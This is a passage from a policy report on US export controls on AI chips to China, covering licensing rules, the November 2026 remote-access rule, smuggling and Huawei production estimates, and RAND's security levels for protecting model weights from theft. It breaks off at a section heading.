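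Neither number covers memory, which is why the H20 was still useful. To write each word or part of a word, a model has to read its weights from memory. If the weights fill 40 gigabytes, an H20 can read them 100 times a second and an H100 about 84 times, so the H20 can answer a single user faster. SemiAnalysis put the H20's advantage in running language models at over 20%. When a chip serves many users at once, each reading of the weights serves all of them, so the H100's faster arithmetic matters more. Tom's Hardware rated the H20 3.3 to 6.69 times slower than the H100 in AI work generally, though 6.69 is just the ratio of their processing speeds.

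Training usually depends more on processing speed than on memory, so the H20 was a poor chip for training a large model from scratch. IFP's *The H20 Problem* still argued for blocking it, because developers now improve a model by having it produce many answers and training it on the good ones, and the H20 was good at producing answers.

### From the first rule to the H200 licenses

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) justified the first controls as a response to China's military modernisation. The 2023 rule gave the same reason and listed the uses that worried the government, including weapons of mass destruction, surveillance, cyberattacks and faster military decisions. The bureau did not adopt the controls to buy time for AI safety.

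The 2022 limits depended partly on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its leading chips with slower connections (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia Readies New AI and HPC GPUs for China Market*). BIS concluded that some chips outside the limits were nearly as good for training AI as the restricted ones. In October 2023 it stopped testing connection speed and began testing performance density, which restricted the A800 and H800. It also extended the license requirement to companies with Chinese parents, wherever they operate, and to more than 40 countries, to make it harder to pass chips on to China.

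Companies complained that they got too little notice of these rules. BIS answered that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment and parts.

In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended American authority over foreign-made goods, tightened the controls on chipmaking equipment and introduced the memory controls. Chinese companies that could no longer buy better chips had more reason to build their own, and the new measures targeted what they would need to do so.

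The Trump administration took office the next month. In April 2025 it required a license for the H20 without changing the TPP and density limits, and in practice it issued none. Tom's Hardware's *Trump lightens chip bans on China* puts Nvidia's write-off at $5.5 billion and AMD's possible losses on a similar chip at about $800 million. The administration reversed itself in July. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had argued that controls push China to develop its own hardware, and that America leads when the whole world builds on American technology. Nvidia would profit from looser controls, though that doesn't make the argument wrong. After the reversal, Chinese regulators barred imports of the H20, apparently to help domestic chipmakers.

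On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, citing the benefits to American manufacturing and taxpayers (Fortune, 2025). The H200 has the same processing speed as the H100 and more memory, so it far exceeds every limit in the 2023 rule. The government kept those limits but changed its treatment of license applications from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

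The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets the conditions. A chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X both fall within these limits. An independent American laboratory has to test samples before export. The seller must show that American customers won't wait longer as a result, and it may ship no more than one chip to China for every two it ships to customers in the United States. Buyers have to screen their own customers, and applicants must list any Chinese companies that would use the chips remotely.

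Just before the announcement, IFP estimated that with no chip sales to China and no smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much computing power as China from chips made in 2026. Unlimited H200 sales would reduce that ratio to between 1.2 and 6.7. If each doubling of the ratio is worth about three months of lead, as IFP's other work suggests, even the smallest of these reductions, from 21 to 6.7, would eventually shorten the lead by about five months. Having newer chips would not fully protect the lead, because developers link many chips together and care about computing power per dollar. IFP calculated that a Chinese lab could use H200s to match an American training cluster for about 50% more money.

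Actual sales have been small. In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published licensing records that are normally confidential. According to Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), they show that companies asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and that the Commerce Department approved 879,000. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged military links. The orders are marked "not shipped" in the records, according to Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026). In July the Commerce official in charge of export controls told Congress that "very few" H200s had gone to China, according to Shepardson and Freifeld of Reuters. Nvidia has since stopped shipping them.

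Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, criticized the licenses anyway, doubting that the department had done any serious security review, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. Nvidia said the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

On 16 November 2026 BIS released a rule on renting chips, which took effect three days later. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States now needs a license if they know that the centre gives, or will give, companies with a headquarters or parent company in China access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The same applies to companies from Russia, Iran and the other countries under a US arms embargo. Twelve million TPP is about 750 H100s, a small fraction of what a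 frontier lab uses. It is also less than a thousandth of the computing power of the chips the government had approved for sale to China between December and May. The comparison is slightly unfair, because a tenant could also rent chips better than the H200, but it shows how differently the government had been treating sales and rentals.

BIS counts linked data centres together if they share work. A Chinese company could apparently still rent 700 H100s in each of several unconnected data centres. Those chips would be enough to serve many users, but they would be poorly suited to training a large model, because training needs chips that exchange data constantly.

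The data centre's owner also needs authorisation if it starts renting to a Chinese company after the chips arrive. Operators already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Suppliers must ask data centres who their customers are and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. The rule also covers computing power used to train models for restricted companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops and social networks, are exempt if the supplier reports them.

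BIS used the same rule to require licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it thinks buyers there are unusually likely to pass chips on. American companies are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports. The rule also makes it harder for Chinese designers to order advanced chips from foreign factories, and Samsung and TSMC paused some shipments while they waited for licenses. The rule formally rescinds the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited chip exports country by country.

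The legal basis for restricting remote access is uncertain. BIS used to advise that providing computing power over a network was a service outside its rules, since nothing crosses a border to the customer. It also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it that authority, but Congress never passed it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore questions whether existing law supports every part of the rule. BIS now maintains that the 2023 rule already prohibited such rentals. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks this claim, and companies that spent three years building data centres for Chinese tenants are unlikely to accept it.

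### Bills before Congress

Three bills would put parts of this policy into law and go further. All three are in the annual defence bill.

The AI OVERWATCH Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, or others of similar power, to China for at least 18 months and give Congress more oversight of chip exports. The administration already refuses to allow sales of Blackwell, the generation after the H200, to China, so the bill would mainly stop a president from changing his mind, as Trump did over the H20 and the H200. The bill would also restrict remote access, which would probably remove much of the legal doubt about the November rule.

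Under the MATCH Act, American officials would first negotiate with allies over controls on chipmaking equipment. If the talks did not produce controls, the officials would restrict foreign companies' sales to China themselves. An earlier version banned ASML and other toolmakers from servicing restricted machines in China. The current text allows servicing with American permission, according to The Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs*. China accounts for about a fifth of ASML's expected revenue in 2026, so the softer wording matters a good deal to the company.

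The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad.

A House committee approved the OVERWATCH Act by 42 votes to 2 in January, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026), and the Chip Security Act in March. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that momentum grew in November after Huang admitted to an affair with a woman whom US intelligence officials suspected of working for China. She was a former executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company already accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Beijing calls the spying claims unfounded.

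On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, the last committee chairman whose consent the sponsors needed, agreed to keep the three bills in the defence package. As of 5 December both chambers still had to pass the final text and the president had to sign it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so this one will probably become law. But Nvidia, with the White House's help, got an earlier chip bill, the GAIN AI Act, removed from last year's package.

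### Checking where a chip is

Smuggling depends on nobody checking where a chip is after it reaches its declared buyer. Location verification would let an exporter or a government confirm remotely that a chip sold to a company in Singapore, for example, is still there.

One well-known proposal uses the speed of light to check where a chip is. The maker puts a secret key inside the chip. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with the key and sends it back. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the chip must be within 150 × *t* kilometres of the server. If a server in Singapore gets a valid reply in five milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 kilometres away, so it can't be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 kilometres away. Real networks are slower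 than light, so the chip is probably much closer.

Someone trying to cheat can delay a chip's reply but can't speed it up, so a chip in Shanghai can't appear to be in Singapore unless somebody extracts its key. The method works less well near a border. A five-millisecond reply to a server in Hanoi would not rule out China, which is less than 200 kilometres away. A congested network can also slow replies from chips that haven't been moved, so a late reply is a reason to investigate but doesn't by itself prove that a chip is in the wrong place. A chip that stops replying might have been smuggled, or it might be broken or switched off, and someone would have to go and check.

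Knowing a chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. A Blackwell in a Malaysian data centre would pass every location check while a Chinese lab trained a model on it remotely. For remote access, the government still depends on data centres to know their customers and tell the truth about them.

On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of processors for US government audits. This undercuts an earlier claim, made by an industry group that includes Nvidia, that chip tracking was untested and possibly infeasible. But a customer who intends to smuggle chips has a strong motive to tamper with software on his own servers, so the location reports would be much stronger evidence if each chip signed its own with a key the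 customer couldn't access.

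## What chip controls have done to China's AI

Nobody can observe how China's AI would have developed without US limits on chip sales, so analysts rely on indirect evidence. They count the chips Chinese companies have obtained despite the controls, watch what happens when the US government changes a rule, and listen to what Chinese executives tell investors. Much of the counting comes from American groups that want tighter controls, and much of it depends on guesses about what people are hiding.

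### Where China's compute comes from

Analysts usually measure computing power in H100-equivalents, meaning a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers divided by that of Nvidia's H100. The unit suits training AI models better than running them, because it ignores memory speed. An H20 counts as only 0.15 of an H100, even though its memory is faster.

The count in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from April 2026, covers chips that Chinese companies own and chips that they rent.

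| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Sold by Chinese chip companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Rented in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

A colleague's separate estimate, based on the compute that China's models need for training and daily use, also came to about 2.8 million. ChinaTalk still trusts the total only to within an order of magnitude. It asked the four big American cloud companies what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would say.

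Hindustan Times reports that IFP's newer estimate attributes nearly a quarter of China's compute supply to rented remote access and a further fifth to smuggling. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts the rented share at a fifth, while an analyst at Hutong Research put it at 30% in The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*. IFP expected rented compute to reach about a million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, which implies a total supply of a little over four million. Before the November rule, it expected rented compute to nearly triple in 2027.

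The most advanced work depends on foreign chips even more than these shares suggest, because rented chips sit in larger clusters than Chinese-made ones. Of the compute that could train a leading model, ChinaTalk estimates that a third is rented. That third is about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, roughly what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. An analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, suggests that four Chinese labs trained six leading models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which they could only have rented or smuggled.

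Chinese companies also buy Nvidia products that fall just below the legal limits. According to 80,000 Hours, they bought more than a million graphics cards normally used for gaming and design this year, and used them for AI. The organization expects American chips to supply about two thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027.

### Smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute excluding rented chips. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

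Epoch made the estimate in two ways. First it added up the chips that indictments and news reports describe as diverted or missing, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and corrected for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. Then it multiplied the number of dealers selling banned chips inside China by what a typical dealer seems to sell, and got 700,000. The similar results are encouraging, but the first depends heavily on Epoch's guess that investigators detect about a quarter of all smuggling. Epoch thinks the true rate could be anywhere from 10% to 80%.

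Two cases make up almost 90% of the documented total. American prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware to an intermediary that passed it on to China. Epoch counts this as about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents, although the indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth of servers in China. In the other case, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, but when Nvidia inventoried Megaspeed's sites, it found equipment equal to about 86,000. Epoch allows that none of the missing 50,000 may have reached China. ChinaTalk reports that the Commerce and Justice departments have since confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed.

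Because so much of the evidence comes from two cases, a third of similar size could quickly change the estimates. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when the Supermicro charges became public. The concentration also suggests that enforcement against a few companies could stop much of the trade. After Washington threatened to limit chip shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%, according to 80,000 Hours. Some of that trade may have moved to other countries. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that traces illicit trade, still found signs in Chinese government records and trade data that restricted Nvidia chips were reaching universities and other buyers.

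Smuggling also grows when the rules tighten. The Financial Times reported that dealers sold over $1 billion worth of banned chips in China during the three months in 2025 when Washington blocked the H20. A ban therefore keeps fewer chips out of China than it covers. Smuggled chips cost more, though, and Nvidia won't repair them.

### What Chinese factories can make

Huawei designs China's most powerful AI chips. Epoch AI expects it to produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Each Huawei chip is also much weaker, so the totals in H100-equivalents would be 880,000 and 23 million. That would put Huawei's output at just under 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the end of Epoch's range most favorable to Huawei.

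Even this overstates what China's factories can make, because much of what the table above counts as Chinese contains foreign parts. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* reports that Huawei obtained about three million processor dies from TSMC through a proxy company, with the combined power of about a million H100s. That is more than the table's figure for all Chinese chip companies. Chinese firms also stockpiled more than ten million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before the December 2024 controls, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Half will use a slower type of memory, and the rest will use stockpiled or smuggled stacks.

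Memory is now the tightest limit. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has begun producing HBM3, a generation that South Korean firms began shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of its HBM3 output is usable, Hindustan Times reports. The shortage has pushed the price of Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950DT, above 250,000 yuan ($37,000), according to Inc. Russia. Epoch calculated that a dollar buys 3.4 times as much raw speed from Nvidia's B300 as from the 950DT, assuming the Huawei chip cost $20,000. At $37,000, the ratio is about six.

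Processors are the next limit. Huawei's main manufacturer, SMIC, can't buy ASML's most advanced lithography machines, so it prints fine patterns by exposing the same layer several times on older ones. This is slower, costs more and produces more defects. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia will use for its next chips. Epoch doubts that Chinese-made versions of the advanced machines will arrive before 2030. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper that is usually upbeat about the country's chip industry, quotes a telecoms analyst who calls the machines a remaining bottleneck.

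Huawei's move to smaller dies hints that SMIC's yield, the share of chips that work, is low. Huawei's 2025 flagship, the Ascend 910C, used two dies of about 665 square millimetres, many of them reportedly from TSMC. Its newest chip, the 950, relies much more on SMIC and uses two dies of about 400. A single defect can ruin a die, and if defects fall at random with density D, the share of dies of area A that have none is e^(−DA). At an illustrative 0.2 defects per square centimetre, shrinking the die from 665 to 400 square millimetres raises the yield from 26% to 45%. The smaller dies also make the 950 slower than the 910C it replaces. ChinaTalk's conversion makes a 910C worth 0.77 of an H100, while Epoch puts the 950 at about half. Huawei probably released a slower chip because it can no longer rely on TSMC.

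Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by linking thousands of them. Epoch AI considers this the area where the company competes best, but it uses up the scarce supply of chips, and the software is immature. Huawei sent its own engineers to help DeepSeek train its R2 model on Ascend chips, but they couldn't complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips.

Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to stay about four years behind Nvidia until 2030 in both chip performance and total output. If Huawei had only Chinese memory, its output could remain around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. In Epoch's optimistic scenario, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028. The evidence that controls constrain China is strongest in chip production. China has plenty of engineers, money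 and electricity, but its factories lack the things foreign governments refuse to let them buy.

### Shortages before and after the November rule

Chinese AI companies were short of compute well before the November rule on remote access. Moonshot suspended new subscriptions soon after it released Kimi K3 in July, and apologised in October for limiting use of that model's successor, according to Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba said research had slowed repeatedly over the past year, partly because they lacked chips.

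American companies are short of chips too, so a shortage in China doesn't prove that the controls caused it. Amazon says it can't meet demand for its cloud services this year or next. Better evidence is that companies asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China between December and May. If most were H200s, they would have more computing power than ChinaTalk thinks China had in total. Applicants probably asked for more than they needed, expecting officials to approve only part, but a third of the request would still have raised China's supply by about a quarter.

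On 18 November, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the new rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay the company's next models, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs*. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, warned that its shortage of computing power could worsen over the next two years. Executives have reasons to exaggerate, since they can blame Washington for late products and Beijing may offer help. But bad news can also hurt a listed company's share price, so their warnings deserve more weight than anonymous remarks. One anonymous source familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the gap between the company's major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all overseas compute.

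Zhipu's GLM-5.5, due in November, is also late. The rule can't explain much of that delay, because it is recent and existing data centres still have time to get a licence. VOA reports that one source told Reuters the rule could push the release into 2027 or later. American labs also cracked down on distillation in the same months. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the crackdown should hurt minor updates first, while limits on renting should hurt the large training runs behind flagship models. If he is right, the rule's main effect will show up in 2027.

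Some effects are already visible. The Straits Times reported that banks had paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre that would have served ByteDance, and that at least two of Nvidia's server partners had suspended deliveries to South-east Asia. Oracle had cancelled a reported lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent in early November, before the rule came out, after American officials raised concerns.

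In ChinaTalk's model, every ten percentage points of rented compute that the rule stops sets China's frontier compute back a little over a month by the end of 2028, so stopping half would set it back five to six months. How much the rule stops will depend heavily on enforcement. The exemption for recommendation systems could be a large loophole, because the operator of the two largest sites in Johor, Malaysia's main data centre hub, gets 69% of its revenue from a company that ChinaTalk takes to be ByteDance.

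Those are months of delay in getting chips, and the lead in models would grow by less. If the rule removed all the rented chips, a third of China's frontier compute, the American advantage would grow by a factor of 1.5, or 0.58 of a doubling. At IFP's rate of 3.25 months of lead per doubling, that would add about two months. A long delay in chips becomes a short delay in models because China's compute takes roughly a year to double, by IFP's projections, while better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of ability every few months. The effect on a particular lab could be much larger. Moonshot and Alibaba rely more than others on overseas Nvidia chips, according to Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei.

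### DeepSeek and the efficiency argument

Critics of the controls argue that scarcity made Chinese engineers better. Their main example is DeepSeek, which reported in the winter of 2024–25 that it had trained a model close to the best American ones for about $6 million. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day. *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025), by staff at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, argues that chip scarcity probably encouraged many of the innovations that Chinese labs have since shared. Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that distillation doesn't fully explain how Chinese labs built world-class models.

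In January 2025, Amodei disputed the claim that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost American companies billions, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a comparable model, had cost a few tens of millions. He estimated that the price of a given level of ability was already falling about fourfold a year, so a cheaper model several months later was roughly what one should expect. Companies spend such savings on training smarter models, he argued, so they want as many chips as before. He expected that AI smarter than almost all people would take millions of chips and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China couldn't get those chips, he wrote, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while.

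His argument about cost holds up well. The $6 million covered only the final training run, not the research and failed experiments before it. DeepSeek also used H800s, which Nvidia sold to China legally for about a year. Its success is therefore weak evidence about what a lab can do without good chips, though it shows that the 2022 rule was badly drawn. DeepSeek's methods are also public, and American labs can apply them with far more compute.

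Amodei was less right about supply. He treated the controls as a way to keep China from getting millions of chips, but by ChinaTalk's count, China got that many under the controls as the government enforced them. It rented a large share of the chips, though, and spread them over many companies and uses.

The efficiency argument is partly true. Scarcity gave Chinese engineers a strong reason to work on training and running models at low cost, and they are now very good at both. But the labs don't act as if they believe the claim that matters to the strategy, which is that scarcity made China's AI better overall. They go to considerable trouble to rent chips abroad, and since mid-November DeepSeek has limited how much text its chatbot accepts to free chips for training.

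### Self-reliance

Nvidia's argument that controls push China to build its own hardware is harder to dismiss. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia had about 90% of China's AI compute market before the controls. Beijing had been subsidising chipmakers for years, but Chinese AI companies preferred Nvidia and had no reason to struggle with Huawei's software. An essay in American Affairs disputes the common claim that China always pursued self-reliance in chips aggressively. On this view, US controls led Chinese companies to buy from Huawei, which Beijing's subsidies had failed to do.

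Nvidia's share of AI accelerator shipments in China fell to 34% in the first half of 2026, while Huawei's reached 28%, according to Yeniçağ's *Çin pazarında yapay zekâ depremi*. Nvidia sold 678,000 units, 44% fewer than a year earlier, a drop of about 530,000 that nearly equals Huawei's sales of 572,000. Huawei's Eric Xu says his company's chips already outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). TrendForce (2026), a market research firm, expects Chinese suppliers to take nearly 90% of the high-end market this year. The bank UBS expects them to reach a similar share of all AI processors only in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. The two forecasts may be compatible if much of what Nvidia still sells in China is less powerful than the chips TrendForce calls high-end.

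Market share, however, is a poor measure of China's computing power. A country that buys 90% of its chips at home can still be short of compute if it makes very few. For supporters of the controls, the more worrying effect is on China's skill in designing chips and software. Epoch AI describes a possible cycle in which Chinese labs work with Ascend chips, find faults, and help Huawei improve its software and its next designs. Nvidia's software became dominant through the same kind of cooperation with leading AI companies. Epoch thinks the cycle has only just begun, and Chinese labs still choose Nvidia when they can.

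Beijing's treatment of the H200 weakens Nvidia's argument. Once Washington began to license sales, the Chinese government told companies to keep their Nvidia purchases for overseas operations, although the American licences required the chips to stay in China. These conflicting rules brought shipments to a standstill at customs, according to the newsletter AI Central. Beijing has also withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter from Hong Kong, Reuters reported in early November. Those chips have roughly two thirds of the processing power of Huawei's output for the year. By turning them away during a shortage, Beijing has put its own industry ahead of having more compute next year, and selling it more chips probably won't change its mind. Mike Kuiken, vice chair of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, similarly concludes that Beijing intends to steal the technology,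 build it, or both.

Beijing's refusal also makes the controls look more effective than they are, because it causes some of China's present shortage. Nobody knows whether Beijing would have become so determined without the restrictions of 2022 and 2023. Those rules showed Chinese leaders that a foreign government could cut off their chips, which is a good reason to want a domestic supply even after that government relents.

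The objection that controls push China toward self-reliance applies mainly to controls on finished chips, since the controls on equipment and memory limit what Huawei can make. Nvidia's preferred policy of selling China chips but not chipmaking equipment would slow China's progress toward independence but give its labs much more compute in the meantime. Supporters of the strategy want both kinds of control, so they accept some extra Chinese effort to become self-reliant in exchange for China having less compute now. Whether they are right depends on how long the controls keep China short of compute.

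### Why the timing decides it

If AI that could cause a catastrophe arrives by about 2028, the controls look worthwhile. On every estimate above, Chinese factories can't replace foreign chips by then, and extra customers won't help Huawei much while memory and lithography limit its output. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that the controls are really about advanced AI, and that semiconductors matter only as the means to it. By that standard, gaining a longer lead in 2028 matters more than avoiding a stronger Huawei in 2035.

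If such AI arrives in the mid-2030s, the same policy may look like a mistake. By then China could have its own lithography machines, ten years of experience with its own chips and software, and far more electricity than the United States, which would leave Washington with nothing to withhold. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts an early arrival, concedes that China will be in a strong position if AI doesn't start improving itself explosively until the 2030s. It also thinks that strict enforcement, extended to key equipment and components, could delay Chinese independence until the late 2030s. Tool controls might therefore still be worthwhile in a slow scenario where chip controls alone would not.

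China's dependence on American technology gives Washington leverage only while it lasts, and cutting off supply uses that leverage up. Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggested in May that the United States might have had a strategic reason to leave cloud access open. American officials could see some of what Chinese companies were doing, American firms kept the business, and Washington could still threaten a cutoff. Rented chips give more leverage than sold ones because the owner can switch them off, whereas a seller cannot recall an H200 already in China. The November rule began to carry out the threat. If the critical years are 2027 and 2028, the timing was about right. If they are a decade away, Washington has used its best means of pressure too early and given Chinese companies another reason to abandon American technology permanently. A scholar who advises the Chinese government told The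 Straits Times that he and his colleagues prefer to see the curbs as "a window period to grow ourselves".

Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs. DeepSeek is training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to people familiar with the matter. If it can train V5 mainly on Huawei hardware, which it failed to do with R2, the controls will lose their effect sooner than Epoch's production figures suggest, at least on labs that can get enough Ascend chips. DeepSeek and other buyers already wait more than a year for the newest ones.

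## Protecting model weights and research secrets from theft

Chip controls slow down a rival that has to train its own models, but they do much less against one that steals a model, because theft removes the need for training and most of the need for chips. A developer may spend billions of dollars on the computers, staff and failed experiments behind a frontier model, yet an intelligence service could copy the resulting file in an afternoon.

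### What a thief gets

The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, according to RAND. Training such a model takes tens of thousands of chips working for months, but a thief needs far fewer to run it. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so two ordinary eight-chip servers have enough memory to run a one-terabyte model. The thief can also run the model without the safeguards that its developer applies to paying customers, as ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) points out.

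A shortage of chips still limits what a country can do with a stolen model. Amodei's "country of geniuses" consists of millions of copies of a model, and a state with a fraction of America's compute could run only a fraction as many. A stolen model would therefore help China's hackers or weapons scientists, who need only a few copies, more than China's economy.

Thieves can also steal research methods. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND publication, defines these as the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. A better training method improves every model the thief builds afterwards, provided the thief has the chips and engineers to use it, whereas stolen weights provide only one finished model that soon goes out of date.

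RAND's figures allow a rough estimate of how much progress a thief would gain from stolen methods. Better methods make a given amount of compute about three times as effective each year, and developers increase the amount of compute about fivefold. Effective compute therefore grows about 15-fold a year and doubles about every three months, close to IFP's estimate that each doubling adds 3.25 months of lead. A thief who took a full year of new methods would triple their effective compute, which is 1.6 doublings, or about five months of progress. The gain would last until the thief's own researchers would have found the same methods.

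Methods are also harder to guard than weights. A company can keep its weights on a few servers, but its methods are in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Participants in RAND's workshop said that the central idea of the transformer, the design behind most language models, is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

### RAND's five security levels

Most discussion of this problem uses a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), which sorts attackers into five classes by skill and resources and defines a security level (SL) to match each class. The paper draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies.

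| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical measures at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Access logs, login with more than a password |
| SL2 | Professionals making an opportunistic or moderate effort | Weights only on servers, guarded data centres |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through restricted software |
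| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states put first | A network with no outside connection, eight independent layers of defence |

RAND lists 38 ways to get at a model's weights, in nine categories. Attackers can run unauthorised code, steal login credentials, break the system that controls access, or find a way around it. Some attacks are specific to AI, including distillation, which needs no break-in. Others involve eavesdropping, physical entry, compromised suppliers, and spying through people by bribery, extortion or planting a job candidate. One successful attack is usually enough, so excellent software security does not make up for an employee who takes a bribe.

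The experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels but disagreed sharply about the top ones. Some thought SL3 would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND warns that its levels are not a standard, so two competent assessors could rate the same company differently.

Some experts told RAND that limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights would have almost no downside, while others said it would severely harm legitimate use. A one-terabyte file takes a little over two hours to copy at one gigabit a second but three months at one megabit a second, which gives defenders time to notice. Because text takes up so little space, the slower connection could still carry about 30,000 words or parts of words a second. That is plenty for a research team but enough for only about 600 customers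 receiving 50 a second each, which may explain the disagreement.

RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, and that defences against the most capable attackers might take about five years to develop.

### What others have built on the levels

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, has tried to turn the top security level into something a company could build. Its draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 specialists whose skills are years ahead of public knowledge and who can spend up to $1 billion. It would keep the weights in enclaves, each inside a single building, on a network with no connection to the outside world. Nobody could enter the most sensitive areas alone. Security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft.

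The draft leaves open whether companies can vet staff well enough without government help. It also leaves open whether an encrypted link between distant sites can withstand a determined state, which nobody knows. If the link can't, developers would have to carry data between enclaves on physical disks, which might rule out training one model across several data centres.

The Task Force wants companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5, the strongest level of protection, within six months of deciding to. It is thinking mainly of companies close to automating AI research. OpenAI expects automated researchers by 2028, so SL5 might come too late even if the work stays on schedule. Six months is also about as long as the American lead in released models.

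Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scale to research methods, defining five matching levels and listing 44 ways secrets can leak. The US government is also working on security. Guo and Tomlinson (2026) examine threats to AI data centres in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a July draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The law firm Wiley explains in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that the draft carries out a request in the White House's AI Action Plan for new standards for high-security sites. NIST (2026) also put a RAND standard for SL3 and the Task Force's SL5 work on the agenda of a workshop that month. Nevo calls for faster progress in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, through a national programme to reach the top level. He argues that AI will increasingly help weaker attackers, so a company has to keep improving its security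 just to stay at the same level.

### How secure the developers are

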